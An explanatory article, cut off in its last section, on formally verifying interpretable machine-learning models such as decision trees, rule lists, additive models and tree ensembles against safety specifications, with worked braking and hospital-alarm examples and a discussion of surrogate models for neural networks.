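# Verifying interpretable models against safety specifications in medicine and autonomous driving

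## What a safety proof about a learned model claims and assumes

Formal verification means proving, by mathematical or exhaustive analysis, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement for every input in a stated set. It developed around computer chips and conventional software, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use it. Researchers have since tried to apply it to models learned from data, including models that might choose a drug dose or apply a car's brakes. Much of this work concerns neural networks, whose inner workings people cannot simply read, but some concerns learned models that people can read, such as short decision trees. Proofs about these models are often easy, because a short tree sorts its inputs into a small number of cases. It is harder to determine how much such a proof contributes to safety on a hospital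 ward or a road.

### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is a learned model whose whole decision rule a person can read and follow. The textbook example is the decision tree, which Blockeel, Devos and colleagues (2023), in *Decision trees*, describe as a procedure that runs one test after another on an input, with each outcome determining the next test, until the answer is certain. A rule list works similarly but uses a single chain of if-then rules. A scoring system adds up small whole-number points. Doctors have used scoring systems for decades, and a well-known example is the CHADS₂ score for stroke risk. An additive model has a separate curve for each input and computes its output from the sum of the curves' heights.

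Researchers disagree about which models count as interpretable. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, tie interpretability to constraints that differ by field, and they separate fully interpretable models, whose entire calculation a human can understand, from partially interpretable ones. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat transparency as a set of overlapping ideas and use simplicity as a practical proxy for it. Tree ensembles, which add or average the outputs of many decision trees, are hard to classify because a person can read each tree but cannot follow the combined output of several hundred.

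Rudin and colleagues point out that being able to read a model is no reason to trust it. An interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A safety specification is a precise statement, usually a formula, of what a system must always or never do. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) splits it into two parts. The precondition defines the inputs the specification covers, and the postcondition defines the outputs that count as safe for those inputs. In "If blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL, never recommend insulin", the precondition is that blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and the postcondition is that the model does not recommend insulin.

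Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the set of inputs should contain everything the model might receive, however improbable. Their example is a body temperature of 27 °C, which a severely hypothermic patient can have but a training set may well lack. The set can also deliberately extend beyond the training data. For example, a hospital with a model trained only on men can ask for the model's worst behaviour on women before using it for any of them.

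Testing means running the model on chosen or sampled inputs, and it establishes nothing certain about the rest. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of this problem in *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers. It did about 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, so trying all 2⁵⁴ would have taken some 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as long as the tester treats the machine as a black box. A tester who looks inside can use the machine's structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. Dijkstra also proposed that programmers give up on arbitrary programs and look for the subclass of "intellectually manageable programs" whose correctness people can establish with a reasonable amount of reasoning. Interpretable models apply much the same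 idea to machine learning, in the hope that a restricted class of models will be easier to verify.

A model with a good test score can still fail formal verification. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways. He then specified four requirements that any sensible model should meet, for example that a site with groundwater deeper than 5 m should not count as at risk. A tree ensemble with 82.5% accuracy on held-out sites violated all four, as did an additive model with 80.1% accuracy.

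One of the four rules covered sites more than 2.5 km from the nearest riverbank or other open face, under weak shaking. Only four of the 7,291 sites fit that description and none had slid, so a test set was very unlikely to expose the fault, but the verifier found a violation at 2.501 km. In the additive model, the groundwater curve lowered the prediction where groundwater was deep, but the curves for slope, shaking and distance together raised it by more. A reader inspecting the curves one at a time could easily miss that.

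The limits of testing have drawn the most attention in self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating reliability through test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. If a fleet drives n miles without a given type of event, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the event happens less than about three times in n miles. Showing that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles therefore takes roughly 300 million miles without one.

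Fleets have begun to reach such distances. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

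This is good evidence, and in one respect it is better than any proof, because the cars met real rain and pedestrians and nobody had to describe either in an equation. But it only shows how often crashes happen. It doesn't identify conditions under which a crash is impossible, and it becomes weaker evidence when the software is updated. Proofs are scarce in this field. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public work on neural driving systems offers better benchmark scores and that formal verification is far less developed.

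### The general form of the claim

Nearly every safety proof about a learned model is an instance of one sentence:

for every starting state x in a set X, the model M, acting in the environment E from x, satisfies the formula φ.

Wing writes the core of the claim as E, M ⊨ P, where ⊨ means "satisfies" and P is the property, here φ. The model M may give a single answer, such as a diagnostic score, or it may be a policy, which chooses actions repeatedly as the situation changes. E is the environment model, a mathematical description of the patient, vehicle or traffic around M. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the verifier as a procedure that takes the system, the environment and the property as inputs and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the verifier usually also returns a counterexample, a specific input or sequence of events that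 violates the specification.

Real tools often have a third answer, "unknown". Above all, they should be sound, meaning that they never report "safe" when the specification can be broken. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) distinguishes exact methods, which settle the question but struggle with large models, from approximate ones, which scale better and never miss a violation but sometimes raise a false alarm. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves a soundness theorem for a policy. Its procedure repairs faulty controllers and returns each one with either a certificate or the verdict "unknown". If a controller has a certificate, no run that begins in the starting set enters the unsafe set during the first H steps, or ever, if H is infinite.

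The verifier takes E and φ as given. Wing says that one has to assume both are correct, and that engineers may revise either along the way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes building AI systems around guarantees of this type, likewise defines them relative to a model of how the world behaves. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods for programmers, says in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, "You prove conformance to specification." He points out that code can conform and still have bugs because the specification is wrong or because it rests on an assumption that is untrue in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

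### A worked example: when to brake

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle. A small decision tree takes two inputs, the speed v in metres per second and the gap d in metres, and outputs "brake" or "do not brake". It has three branches:

- for v up to 10 m/s, brake if d ≤ 20 m;
- for v above 10 and up to 20 m/s, brake if d ≤ 50 m;
- for v above 20 and up to 30 m/s, brake if d ≤ 110 m.

The specification comes from elementary mechanics. Suppose the brakes take effect after one second, during which the car covers v · 1 s, and the car then slows at a steady 6 m/s², covering a further v²/(2 · 6 m/s²) before it stops. The total stopping distance in metres is D(v) = v + v²/12, with v in m/s. The formula φ requires the tree to output "brake" whenever d ≤ D(v). The set X contains every combination of a speed v from 0 to 30 m/s and a gap d ≥ 0.

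X contains infinitely many pairs, so they cannot all be tested individually. Within each branch, the tree uses a single threshold, T, and leaves the brakes off exactly when d > T. A failure therefore requires a gap d with T < d ≤ D(v), which can exist only if D(v) > T for some speed v in the branch. Since D(v) increases with v, one calculation per branch is enough: if D(v) ≤ T at the branch's top speed, the same holds at every lower speed.

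| Speed band | Tree brakes at | D at the band's top speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m/s | 20 m or less | 10 + 100/12 = 18.3 m | holds |
| above 10, to 20 m/s | 50 m or less | 20 + 400/12 = 53.3 m | fails |
| above 20, to 30 m/s | 110 m or less | 30 + 900/12 = 105 m | holds |

The middle branch fails. One counterexample is v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and d = 52 m. The car needs 53.3 m to stop, but the tree does not trigger braking because d is more than 50 m.

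Testing might well have missed this fault. All the failures lie between about 19.2 and 20 m/s, at gaps between 50 and 53.3 m. If a tester draws speeds up to 30 m/s and gaps up to 150 m at random, about one test in 3,500 fails, so a run of 1,000 tests has about a three in four chance of finding no failures. A grid with speeds in steps of 5 m/s and gaps in steps of 10 m always misses the fault, because at 20 m/s the tree correctly brakes at a gap of 50 m and has no need to brake at 60 m.

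Each of the three calculations in the table is, in a sense, a test. Wayne notes that such tests can complete a proof if one first shows that each tested case represents a whole class of cases.

Raising the middle threshold from 50 m to 54 m fixes the tree. The middle branch now passes because 53.3 is less than 54, and the other two branches have not changed, so φ holds for every pair in X. φ may not hold outside X. At 31 m/s, for example, the car would need 111.1 m, so a tree that kept its last threshold of 110 m at higher speeds would fail again.

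Kumar recommends checking a model, repairing it and checking it again, but his own repairs had much larger drawbacks than the braking tree's. He forced the additive model's four curves to run in the physically correct directions. The verifier then proved three of the four rules, but accuracy fell from 80.1% to 67.2%. The groundwater rule still failed narrowly at a depth of 5.003 m, where the model gave a 50.3% probability of sliding. None of the 33 variants he trained both exceeded 80% accuracy and satisfied every rule. The braking tree's repair seems to have no drawbacks only because φ does not penalize braking early.

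### Seven assumptions between the proof and a safe car

The repaired tree provably satisfies φ for every pair in X, but whether a car running it is safe depends on seven further assumptions.

1. The check is feasible for this kind of model. Three calculations settled a three-branch tree, but the same question about a large ensemble or a neural network may exhaust any computer.
2. The model checked is the one that runs. If the car actually runs a neural network, and the tree only imitates it, the proof is about the imitation.
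3. The formula captures safety. A tree that always brakes satisfies φ perfectly, and a car that stops dead on a motorway endangers everyone behind it.
4. The proof covers behaviour over time. φ concerns one decision at one instant, whereas stopping short of the obstacle takes a whole sequence of them, which calls for a closed-loop proof about the policy together with the surroundings that its actions change.
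5. The environment model covers the world. On ice no car slows at 6 m/s², and some obstacles move.
6. The inputs report the true state. A radar that overstates the gap by a few metres is enough to defeat the 54 m threshold.
7. All this stays true after release. Brake pads wear, and someone may retrain the tree next spring.

These assumptions work jointly. If the fifth fails, success on the other six does not make up for it.

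*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which is proved about a model, from an operational guarantee, which is what one wants to be true of the physical system. The abstract guarantee implies the operational one only when the assumptions hold for that system in its actual surroundings. If they don't hold, the abstract guarantee is still true of the mathematical model.

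Li and colleagues also found 423 assumptions in 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime monitoring of physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, meaning how researchers had simplified the system and how far they trusted the resulting model. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Li and colleagues allow that some papers may fold their sensors into the general model, so the true share could be somewhat higher, but it is still small given how much a braking decision depends on knowing the gap. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) similarly argues that when a safety filter is added to a robot running a large neural model, the filter's guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of the robot's state and the model assumptions behind it.

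### Toy benchmarks

A toy benchmark is a test problem that makes one or more of the seven assumptions true by construction. A standard example is cartpole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. In simulation, the equations of motion fully define the environment, so the environment model is exact. The controller can also receive the exact position and angle, so its inputs match the true state.

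*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses Cartpole and a simulated quadrotor drone, then physical experiments, including some under severe disturbances. The physical experiments are needed because the simulations could not show whether real hardware follows the simulator's equations. The verification is statistical, based on sampled runs, so it provides less certainty than mathematical certification but covers larger operating regions, about 6 times as large for Cartpole and about 224 times as large for the drone.

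Dolcetti and colleagues object that most research on verifying learned models uses architectures and tasks far simpler than those in real use, and that few methods cover the whole system around the model. This is a fair description of the field but a less persuasive criticism of any single benchmark, since it is sensible to study one assumption while holding the others fixed. The problem arises when readers treat a result about the benchmark as a result about a hospital or a road.

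The braking example is also a toy benchmark. It assumes exact values for speed and gap, constant braking at 6 m/s² and a stationary obstacle. The check tested only whether the tree matched the formula.

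## Which interpretable models are easy to check

Checking the braking tree took only three calculations, but the first of the seven assumptions is that a check remains feasible for the model a hospital or carmaker wants to use. Small decision trees are easy both to read and to verify. Some other readable models are hard to verify, and software can sometimes check models that nobody could read.

### Being readable and being checkable

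Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019, when she argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. As Wei and colleagues summarise the argument, an added explanation is separate from the model that makes the predictions, so the two can disagree. The explanation may suggest that an unusual patient's case is harmless while the model gives a disastrous answer. This mismatch cannot arise when people read the model itself.

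The argument concerns what people can see and does not address how much work it takes to establish a property for every input. "Readable" also has more than one meaning. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) starts from Zachary Lipton's 2018 essay on simulatability, a person's ability to work through a model's calculation. This can refer to the effort of reproducing a single decision by hand or of reading the entire model. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, so reading all of it is tedious, but anyone can follow the ten tests that lead to one answer. Lipton concluded that a compact neural network may be easier to understand as a whole than a very deep tree.

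Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, doubt that people can properly explain even single decisions by reading a tree. Suppose a doctor asks why a tree diagnosed heart disease in a patient. The natural answer is the list of tests along the patient's path. This answer is correct, since every patient with the same results gets the same diagnosis, but some of the tests may make no difference. A set of features is sufficient for a patient's prediction if every possible input that matches the patient on those features gets the same prediction. They therefore accept a sufficient set as an explanation only if no smaller part of it is also sufficient.

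Paths in decision trees are often much longer than necessary because they contain redundant tests. In one published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, the longest paths have 19 tests, and at least 10 are redundant on one of those paths. In trees from a commercial package for learning interpretable models, the average share of redundant tests was about 60% on the worst dataset.

Rule lists can also mislead because the conditions of the rule that fires may not explain the prediction. In one example with six yes/no inputs, the second rule predicts 0 when x₂, x₄ and x₆ are all true. If that rule fires, its three conditions look like the explanation. But they don't guarantee a prediction of 0, because an earlier rule predicts 1 whenever x₁ and x₃ are true. The correct explanation is that x₃ is false while x₄ and x₆ are true, and x₂ is irrelevant.

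A needlessly long explanation is still true, and many doctors would be content with it. The rule-list example is more worrying for safety, because a careful reader could form a false belief about a model of only seven lines. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev propose software as the remedy, and it removed the redundant conditions in a small fraction of a second per case.

### Trees, rule lists and additive models

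A decision tree is easy to check because its leaves divide up the inputs. If each test concerns a single input variable, every leaf corresponds to a box, meaning a range of values for each variable. For each leaf, the verifier checks whether the box overlaps the inputs that the specification covers and, if so, whether the leaf's output is safe. A tree with L leaves needs at most L checks. Three of the braking tree's six leaves output "brake" and cannot violate φ, so only the other three required a calculation.

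A rule list in which each rule tests one input is a lopsided tree with one leaf per rule, and takes no more work to check. But most rule lists people would want to use have rules with several conditions, such as "if the patient is over 60 and has a systolic pressure above 150". An input reaches the tenth rule only by failing the first nine, and it can fail a rule with three conditions in three ways, so there are up to 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of failures. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether a rule list's prediction can be changed at all is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the list. Polynomial-time methods exist for trees. Rule lists are readable but hard to check in the worst case, which matters little for a list of ten rules but could matter for one of several hundred.

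Additive models are cheap for a different reason. An additive model computes

f(x) = g⁻¹(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)),

where each f_j is the curve for one input and g⁻¹ is an increasing function that turns the sum into, say, a probability. If each input can vary freely within its own range, the largest possible sum is the sum of the largest values of the separate curves. One search in d dimensions becomes d searches in one dimension, so the cost grows linearly with the number of inputs. This remains true if each curve is itself a small neural network, as in a neural additive model. Such a calculation exposes faults like the one that Kumar found in the additive earthquake model.

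The shortcut fails if some terms depend on two inputs, because two terms may then reach their maximum at different values of a shared input. It also fails if the specification relates inputs to each other, as the braking rule does.

For example, suppose an additive model replaces the braking tree, computing the score s = 10 + 4v − d and braking whenever s ≥ 0. This model is safe because it brakes at every gap up to 4v + 10 metres, which is more than the stopping distance D(v) = v + v²/12 at all speeds up to 30 m/s. But φ requires braking when d ≤ D(v), and these cases do not form a box. The smallest box around them runs from 0 to 30 m/s and from 0 to 105 m. The lowest score in that box is 10 + 0 − 105 = −95, for a stationary car 105 m from the obstacle. The verifier raises a false alarm because that car does not need to brake.

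Cutting the speeds into narrow enough bands solves the problem. In a band from v₁ to v₂, the score is at least 10 + 4v₁ − D(v₂). With the three bands of the original tree, this lower bound is −8.3, −3.3 and −15, so the check is still inconclusive in all three. With six bands of 5 m/s each, the bounds are 2.9, 11.7, 16.3, 16.7, 12.9 and 5, all positive, which completes the proof. Six sums take very little computation, but if a specification tied ten inputs together and each needed six bands, there would be about 60 million combinations of bands to check.

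### Why tree ensembles are harder

A tree ensemble's output depends on which leaf an input reaches in each tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, give an upper bound of 2^(d·B) leaf combinations for B trees of depth d. For 25 trees of depth 20, that is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible, since no input can satisfy x ≤ 0 in one tree and x > 5 in another. The paper's tool, VoTE, goes through the trees one at a time and discards a combination as soon as no input can reach all the leaves chosen so far.

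How much this helps depends on the number of inputs. Suppose a car averaged the outputs of 100 trees like the braking tree, each with six leaves and its own thresholds. There would be 6¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷. But the trees test only speed and gap, using at most 200 speed thresholds and 300 gap thresholds in total. These divide the plane into at most 201 × 301 = 60,501 rectangles, and the ensemble's output is constant within each, so a laptop could check them all in moments. With ten inputs and 100 thresholds for each, there could be about 10²⁰ boxes.

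No known method avoids this growth in general. Blockeel and colleagues cite a proof by Kantchelian and colleagues that verifying tree ensembles is NP-hard. It is hard because a verifier could be used to solve the Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes n clauses true at once. A typical clause is "A or not B or C". A tree with four leaves can output 1 if such a clause is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum of n such trees reaches n only if all the clauses are true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether an ensemble's output can reach n would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

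Kohler and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues for the result that the computation needed to formally verify a neural network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. So in the worst case, ensembles are hard to verify, like neural networks and unlike the single trees they consist of.

Verifiers avoid the worst case by calculating bounds first. VoTE can add up the smallest leaf value from each tree, then do the same with the largest. The ensemble's output must lie between the two totals, so a specification that holds for the whole interval holds for the model. If the interval is too wide, VoTE runs the exact search. A later tool, Veritas, keeps an upper and a lower bound that tighten as it runs, and it gives an exact answer if left to finish. Its developers asked whether a person aged 40 to 50 with a body mass index below 20 could get a predicted stroke risk above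 5%. Once the upper bound falls below 5%, the answer is no and the search can stop. Blockeel and colleagues recommend Veritas and an older method based on integer programming for checking robustness, though one of them, Laurens Devos, also led the work on Veritas.

*Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) presents a different method, the Tree Ensemble Accreditor (TEA). TEA encodes the ensemble and the negation of the specification as one Boolean formula and passes it to a satisfiability solver. When a combination of values fails, modern solvers record why and skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

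VoTE and TEA have both run on two standard tasks. One is predicting whether two simulated vehicles will collide, from six inputs such as distance and speed. The other is recognising handwritten digits from 784 pixels. In both, the tools tested robustness, meaning whether the prediction stays the same when the inputs change slightly. The times below are totals for 3,000 collision cases or 10,500 digit images.

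| Tool and task | Ensemble | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoTE, collision | random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 94.5% | 2,520 s |
| TEA, collision | random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 94.7% | 1,950 s |
| TEA, collision | random forest, 20 trees, depth 5 | 82.1% | 3.6 s |
| VoTE, collision | boosted trees, 20 trees, depth 5 | 93.4% | 1 s |
| VoTE, digits, 5 × 5 pixels at a time | random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 96.4% | 1,552 s |
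| TEA, digits, all pixels at once | random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 95.8% | 141,558 s |

The small differences between the tools mean little, because Gisolfi trained his own models and took VoTE's times from the earlier publication. With 20 trees of depth 20 on the collision task, TEA was slower than VoTE. The type of ensemble matters much more than the choice of tool. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier trees, so shallow trees are enough. On the collision task, 20 boosted trees of depth 5 came within about a percentage point of the deep forests and took one second to check.

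These are still modest sizes, and checking robustness near known cases is much narrower than checking a specification for all inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE on the digit task to list every possible combination of leaves for trees of depth 10. It finished with four trees, but they stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours.

The most accurate forest that VoTE checked on the collision task had an accuracy of 94.5%, but it stayed correct under all input changes of up to 5% for only 29.6% of the test cases.

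### Comparing a new model with a trusted one

All these checks require someone to think of the specification first. Wei and colleagues suggest a way to find trouble without one, which is to compare the new model f with a reference model f₀ that people already consider safe. They calculate the maximum deviation

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

where D measures how far apart two outputs are and C, the certification set, contains the inputs to be considered. The inputs at which the maximum occurs matter as much as its size.

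Reference models can come from three sources. Some fields have established formulas, such as credit scores in lending or point scores in medicine. In others, experts can inspect a learned model and approve it. The third source is a model that has been in use for a long time or that a regulator has approved. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices show that a changed device is substantially equivalent to an approved one, and a small maximum deviation could serve as evidence.

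The certification set can contain every possible input, or only the inputs within a box of radius r around each record in a dataset. At r = 0 the set is the dataset itself, and increasing r expands it until it includes every possible input.

If both models are trees, the calculation compares every pair of overlapping leaves, of which there are at most L × L₀. If f is additive and f₀ is a tree, it finds the largest and smallest sum of the curves within each leaf of f₀, or 2L₀ sums in total. For a tree ensemble, the method returns an upper and a lower bound. On census data, the upper bound for a random forest fell as the number of trees grew, perhaps because averaging over more trees makes the model smoother.

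One of their experiments used that census data to predict whether people have a high income. The reference was a decision tree, and the new model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of additive model. Capital losses contributed most to the maximum deviation. As the researchers enlarged the certification set, the capital losses in the worst cases settled between 1,598 and 1,759, where the model's curve has a strange dip. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip is probably an artefact of the data. Someone looking through all the curves might also have noticed the dip, but the calculation identified its location directly.

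A second experiment, on US mortgage applications, found two large deviations that call for opposite responses. In the first, the reference tree predicted a low chance of approval for applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. The additive model predicted a much higher chance because these applicants had requested preapproval, which it weighted heavily. An expert might well prefer the tree's prediction.

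In the second case, the tree gave everyone in one large leaf the same 65.2% chance. The additive model gave much lower chances to the weakest applicants in that leaf, who had incomes of at most $28,500, debt payments of 52% of income and loans as large as the value of the house. An expert might conclude that the additive model is better and the tree is too crude. A large deviation is therefore a reason to look more closely, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating it as a score to minimise.

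A small deviation from the reference does not prove that a model is safe either. If both share a fault, the comparison will not reveal it, and a dishonest developer could choose a reference to hide a fault in this way. Driving also has no trusted formula for the whole task. Wei and colleagues suggest using simple references for particular situations, such as stopping or turning when there is an obstacle ahead. The stopping distance D(v) could be the reference for the braking tree.

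They also argue more generally that readability helps. When both models are readable, the input space can be split into a small number π of pieces on which the models change smoothly. After q trials, the largest deviation found then falls short of the true maximum by at most an amount proportional to (π/q)^(β/(d+2β)), where d is the number of input variables and β describes the smoothness. The improvement over a blind search disappears if either model is a black box. Even with two readable models, the guarantee is weak when there are many input variables. With ten variables and β = 1, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many trials. The exact methods for trees and additive models are far more useful.

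### Tuning an alarm on a hospital ward

Gisolfi tried TEA on data from step-down and intensive care units at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The task was to decide whether a bedside alarm signals a severe event that needs a doctor or a mild one that a nurse can handle. He trained two ten-tree ensembles on the same patients, one with a doctor's severity labels and the other with a nurse's. In each tree, a leaf votes "severe" if the proportion of severe cases among its training examples reaches a threshold T.

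He then wrote six rules that the model should never break. One requires a "severe" verdict whenever blood oxygen is 75% or lower, and another requires it whenever the heart rate is above 130. Lowering the threshold T can only add "severe" votes, so a rule that holds at one threshold also holds at every lower one. TEA can search for the highest threshold at which each rule holds, and the hospital can then pick a threshold that satisfies the rules it cares about with the fewest false alarms. Every rule holds at T = 0, but only because the model calls every event severe.

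The model trained on the nurse's labels satisfied the heart-rate rule up to a threshold of T = 0.80, but the model trained on the doctor's labels satisfied it only up to 0.27. At T = 0.5, the nurse's model satisfied three of the six rules. Neither model satisfied the rule for high blood pressure at any useful threshold.

These results cover a very small set of inputs, only patients within 0.08 standard deviations of one of the 837 training examples on every measurement. When Gisolfi widened the margin to 0.25, the nurse's model at T = 0.5 satisfied only two rules, and with no limit neither model satisfied any of the six.

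Gisolfi limits the search because an unrestricted one includes impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic pressure is higher than the systolic, and because no learned model should be expected to work far from its data. He suggests flagging patients outside the margin as having no guarantee. That is honest, but the oxygen rule exists for patients in the most extreme condition, who are likely to be rare in the training data. He presents the tuned threshold as a way to avoid a separate check on the model's output, but a separate check seems better here. If the system raised the alarm whenever any of the six rules required it, regardless of the trees' output, all six would hold for every input.

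### Which policies are readable, and how fair the speed comparisons are

The evidence so far concerns single predictions, but Kohler and colleagues compared policies, which choose actions repeatedly. They trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks that already performed well on simulated control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The simple policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small neural networks.

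Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers used two proxies for Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. They used the time a policy takes to choose one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step Python code, because fast numerical libraries made policies of very different sizes score almost the same.

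No type of policy was best everywhere. Trees made decisions faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. A small network offered the best balance of performance and readability in a lunar landing simulation, while a tree did in the game Pong. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. In the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs even when the policy receives object positions rather than raw pixels, no simple policy reached the target score.

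Kohler and colleagues also object to a common argument for trees. Bastani and colleagues (2018) reported that trees are much faster to verify than networks, but trees and networks need different verification software, so the difference in running time may reflect the programs as much as the models. Kohler and colleagues therefore timed only networks, using random questions about single decisions (some such questions become undecidable over unlimited time). Verification time fell steeply as the networks became simpler.

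The objection also applies to the most striking comparison in Gisolfi's thesis, which concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original system is a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes. Gisolfi compressed a reconstruction of it into a single decision tree and into a set of neural networks. TEA checked the tree against eight specifications, and Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, checked the networks. On the six that both tools settled, the tree was between 5 and about 2,500 times faster to check. On the other two, Reluplex ran past its 12-hour limit, while TEA took 7 seconds on one and just under 5 minutes on the other.

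A newer network verifier might well narrow that gap, but the underlying difference would remain, because a single tree never needs more checks than it has leaves. That limit does not apply to an ensemble, so whether an ensemble is quicker to verify than a network depends on their sizes and on the tools.

Although the tree was easy to verify, it violated five of the eight safety specifications. It is also very unlikely that anyone could read it, because Gisolfi let it grow until it reproduced its training data perfectly.

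### What the checkable models give up

Small decision trees, scoring systems, short rule lists and additive models with one curve per input are both readable and easy to check. Boosted ensembles of shallow trees are often feasible to check, but they are not readable.

Readable models are probably somewhat less accurate. According to Blockeel and colleagues, single trees could never match more complex models such as neural networks, but ensembles can, and boosted trees are widely considered the best choice for tabular data. Hospital records are mostly tabular, apart from scans and written notes. It is less clear how much accuracy a ward would lose by using a single tree, because Gisolfi's clinical study compared two ensembles only with each other, and Wei and colleagues worked with financial and census data. The loss may well be small for some conditions and serious for others, so a hospital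 would have to measure it on its own patients.

Driving poses a different problem because trees do poorly on raw images and sound, where the useful features first have to be constructed, which is what neural networks do best. The collision task and the braking example avoid this by supplying distance and speed as numbers. In a real car that relies on cameras, an interpretable model could decide when to brake only after a neural network had worked out the distance and speed.

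## When an interpretable model stands in for a neural network

A carmaker that needs a neural network may still want a model that people can read. It can get one through distillation, which means training a simpler model to reproduce the network's outputs. The result might be a decision tree that people can read in a minute and check with a few calculations. But the second of the seven assumptions is that the model checked is the one that runs. The carmaker now has two models, so checking the tree meets that assumption only if the tree, rather than the network, controls the brakes.

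### Replacing the network or explaining it

If a decision tree replaces the network, a proof about the tree applies to the deployed system. VIPER, a method from 2018, trains a tree to imitate a neural policy and then uses the tree in its place. The tree may copy some of the network's faults, but a verifier can find those faults. The tree usually performs somewhat worse than the network.

If the network stays in use and a decision tree is used only to explain it, the tree is a surrogate. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies because the two models can give different outputs. A proof about the surrogate therefore establishes nothing about the network unless someone also proves how far apart those outputs can be.

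Suppose a network N sets insulin doses, S is its surrogate, and no dose may exceed a limit c. Two facts are enough:

- |N(x) − S(x)| ≤ ε for every relevant input x;
- S(x) ≤ c − ε for every relevant input x.

If the network's output N(x) never differs from the surrogate's output S(x) by more than ε, then proving that S(x) ≤ c − ε also proves that the network stays within the limit c, because N(x) ≤ S(x) + ε ≤ c. For example, if the limit is 10 units and the models never differ by more than 0.5, the surrogate must stay at or below 9.5. A surrogate that sometimes recommends 9.8 units is within the limit, but this doesn't prove that the network is.

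The same rule applies to the braking example, where the repaired tree brakes at gaps of 20, 54 and 110 m in its three speed bands. Suppose the car runs a network that computes a braking gap N(v) from the speed. The specification φ requires N(v) to be at least the stopping distance D(v). The tree's smallest margin is in the middle band, where it brakes at 54 m and the car needs up to 53.3 m to stop. The proof also holds for the network if its braking gap is never more than 0.6 m shorter than the tree's, since a longer gap still satisfies φ.

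If the network's gap is sometimes 2 m shorter than the tree's, raising the tree's thresholds will not help, because the network controls the car and would stay the same. The difference between the two models would grow by as much as the thresholds rose.

A surrogate can also be too crude to prove that a safe network is safe. A network that always brakes 1 m before it has to, with N(v) = D(v) + 1, satisfies φ at every speed. Just above 10 m/s, it brakes at a gap of about 19.3 m, almost 35 m shorter than the tree's 54 m. The tree approximates the network's smooth curve with only three steps. A tree with many more branches would follow the curve more closely but be harder to read.

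### Why average agreement is not enough

Developers often report the percentage of test inputs on which a surrogate agrees with its network. If the two models agree on 99.9% of inputs and a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, the models disagree 36 times an hour.

Each disagreement would delay the brakes by a tenth of a second, so 36 isolated ones might do little harm. But consecutive inputs in a moving car are very similar, and similar inputs tend to produce similar errors. If all 36 disagreements came in a row, they would last 3.6 seconds. A car at 20 m/s covers 72 m in that time, more than the 53.3 m it needs to stop.

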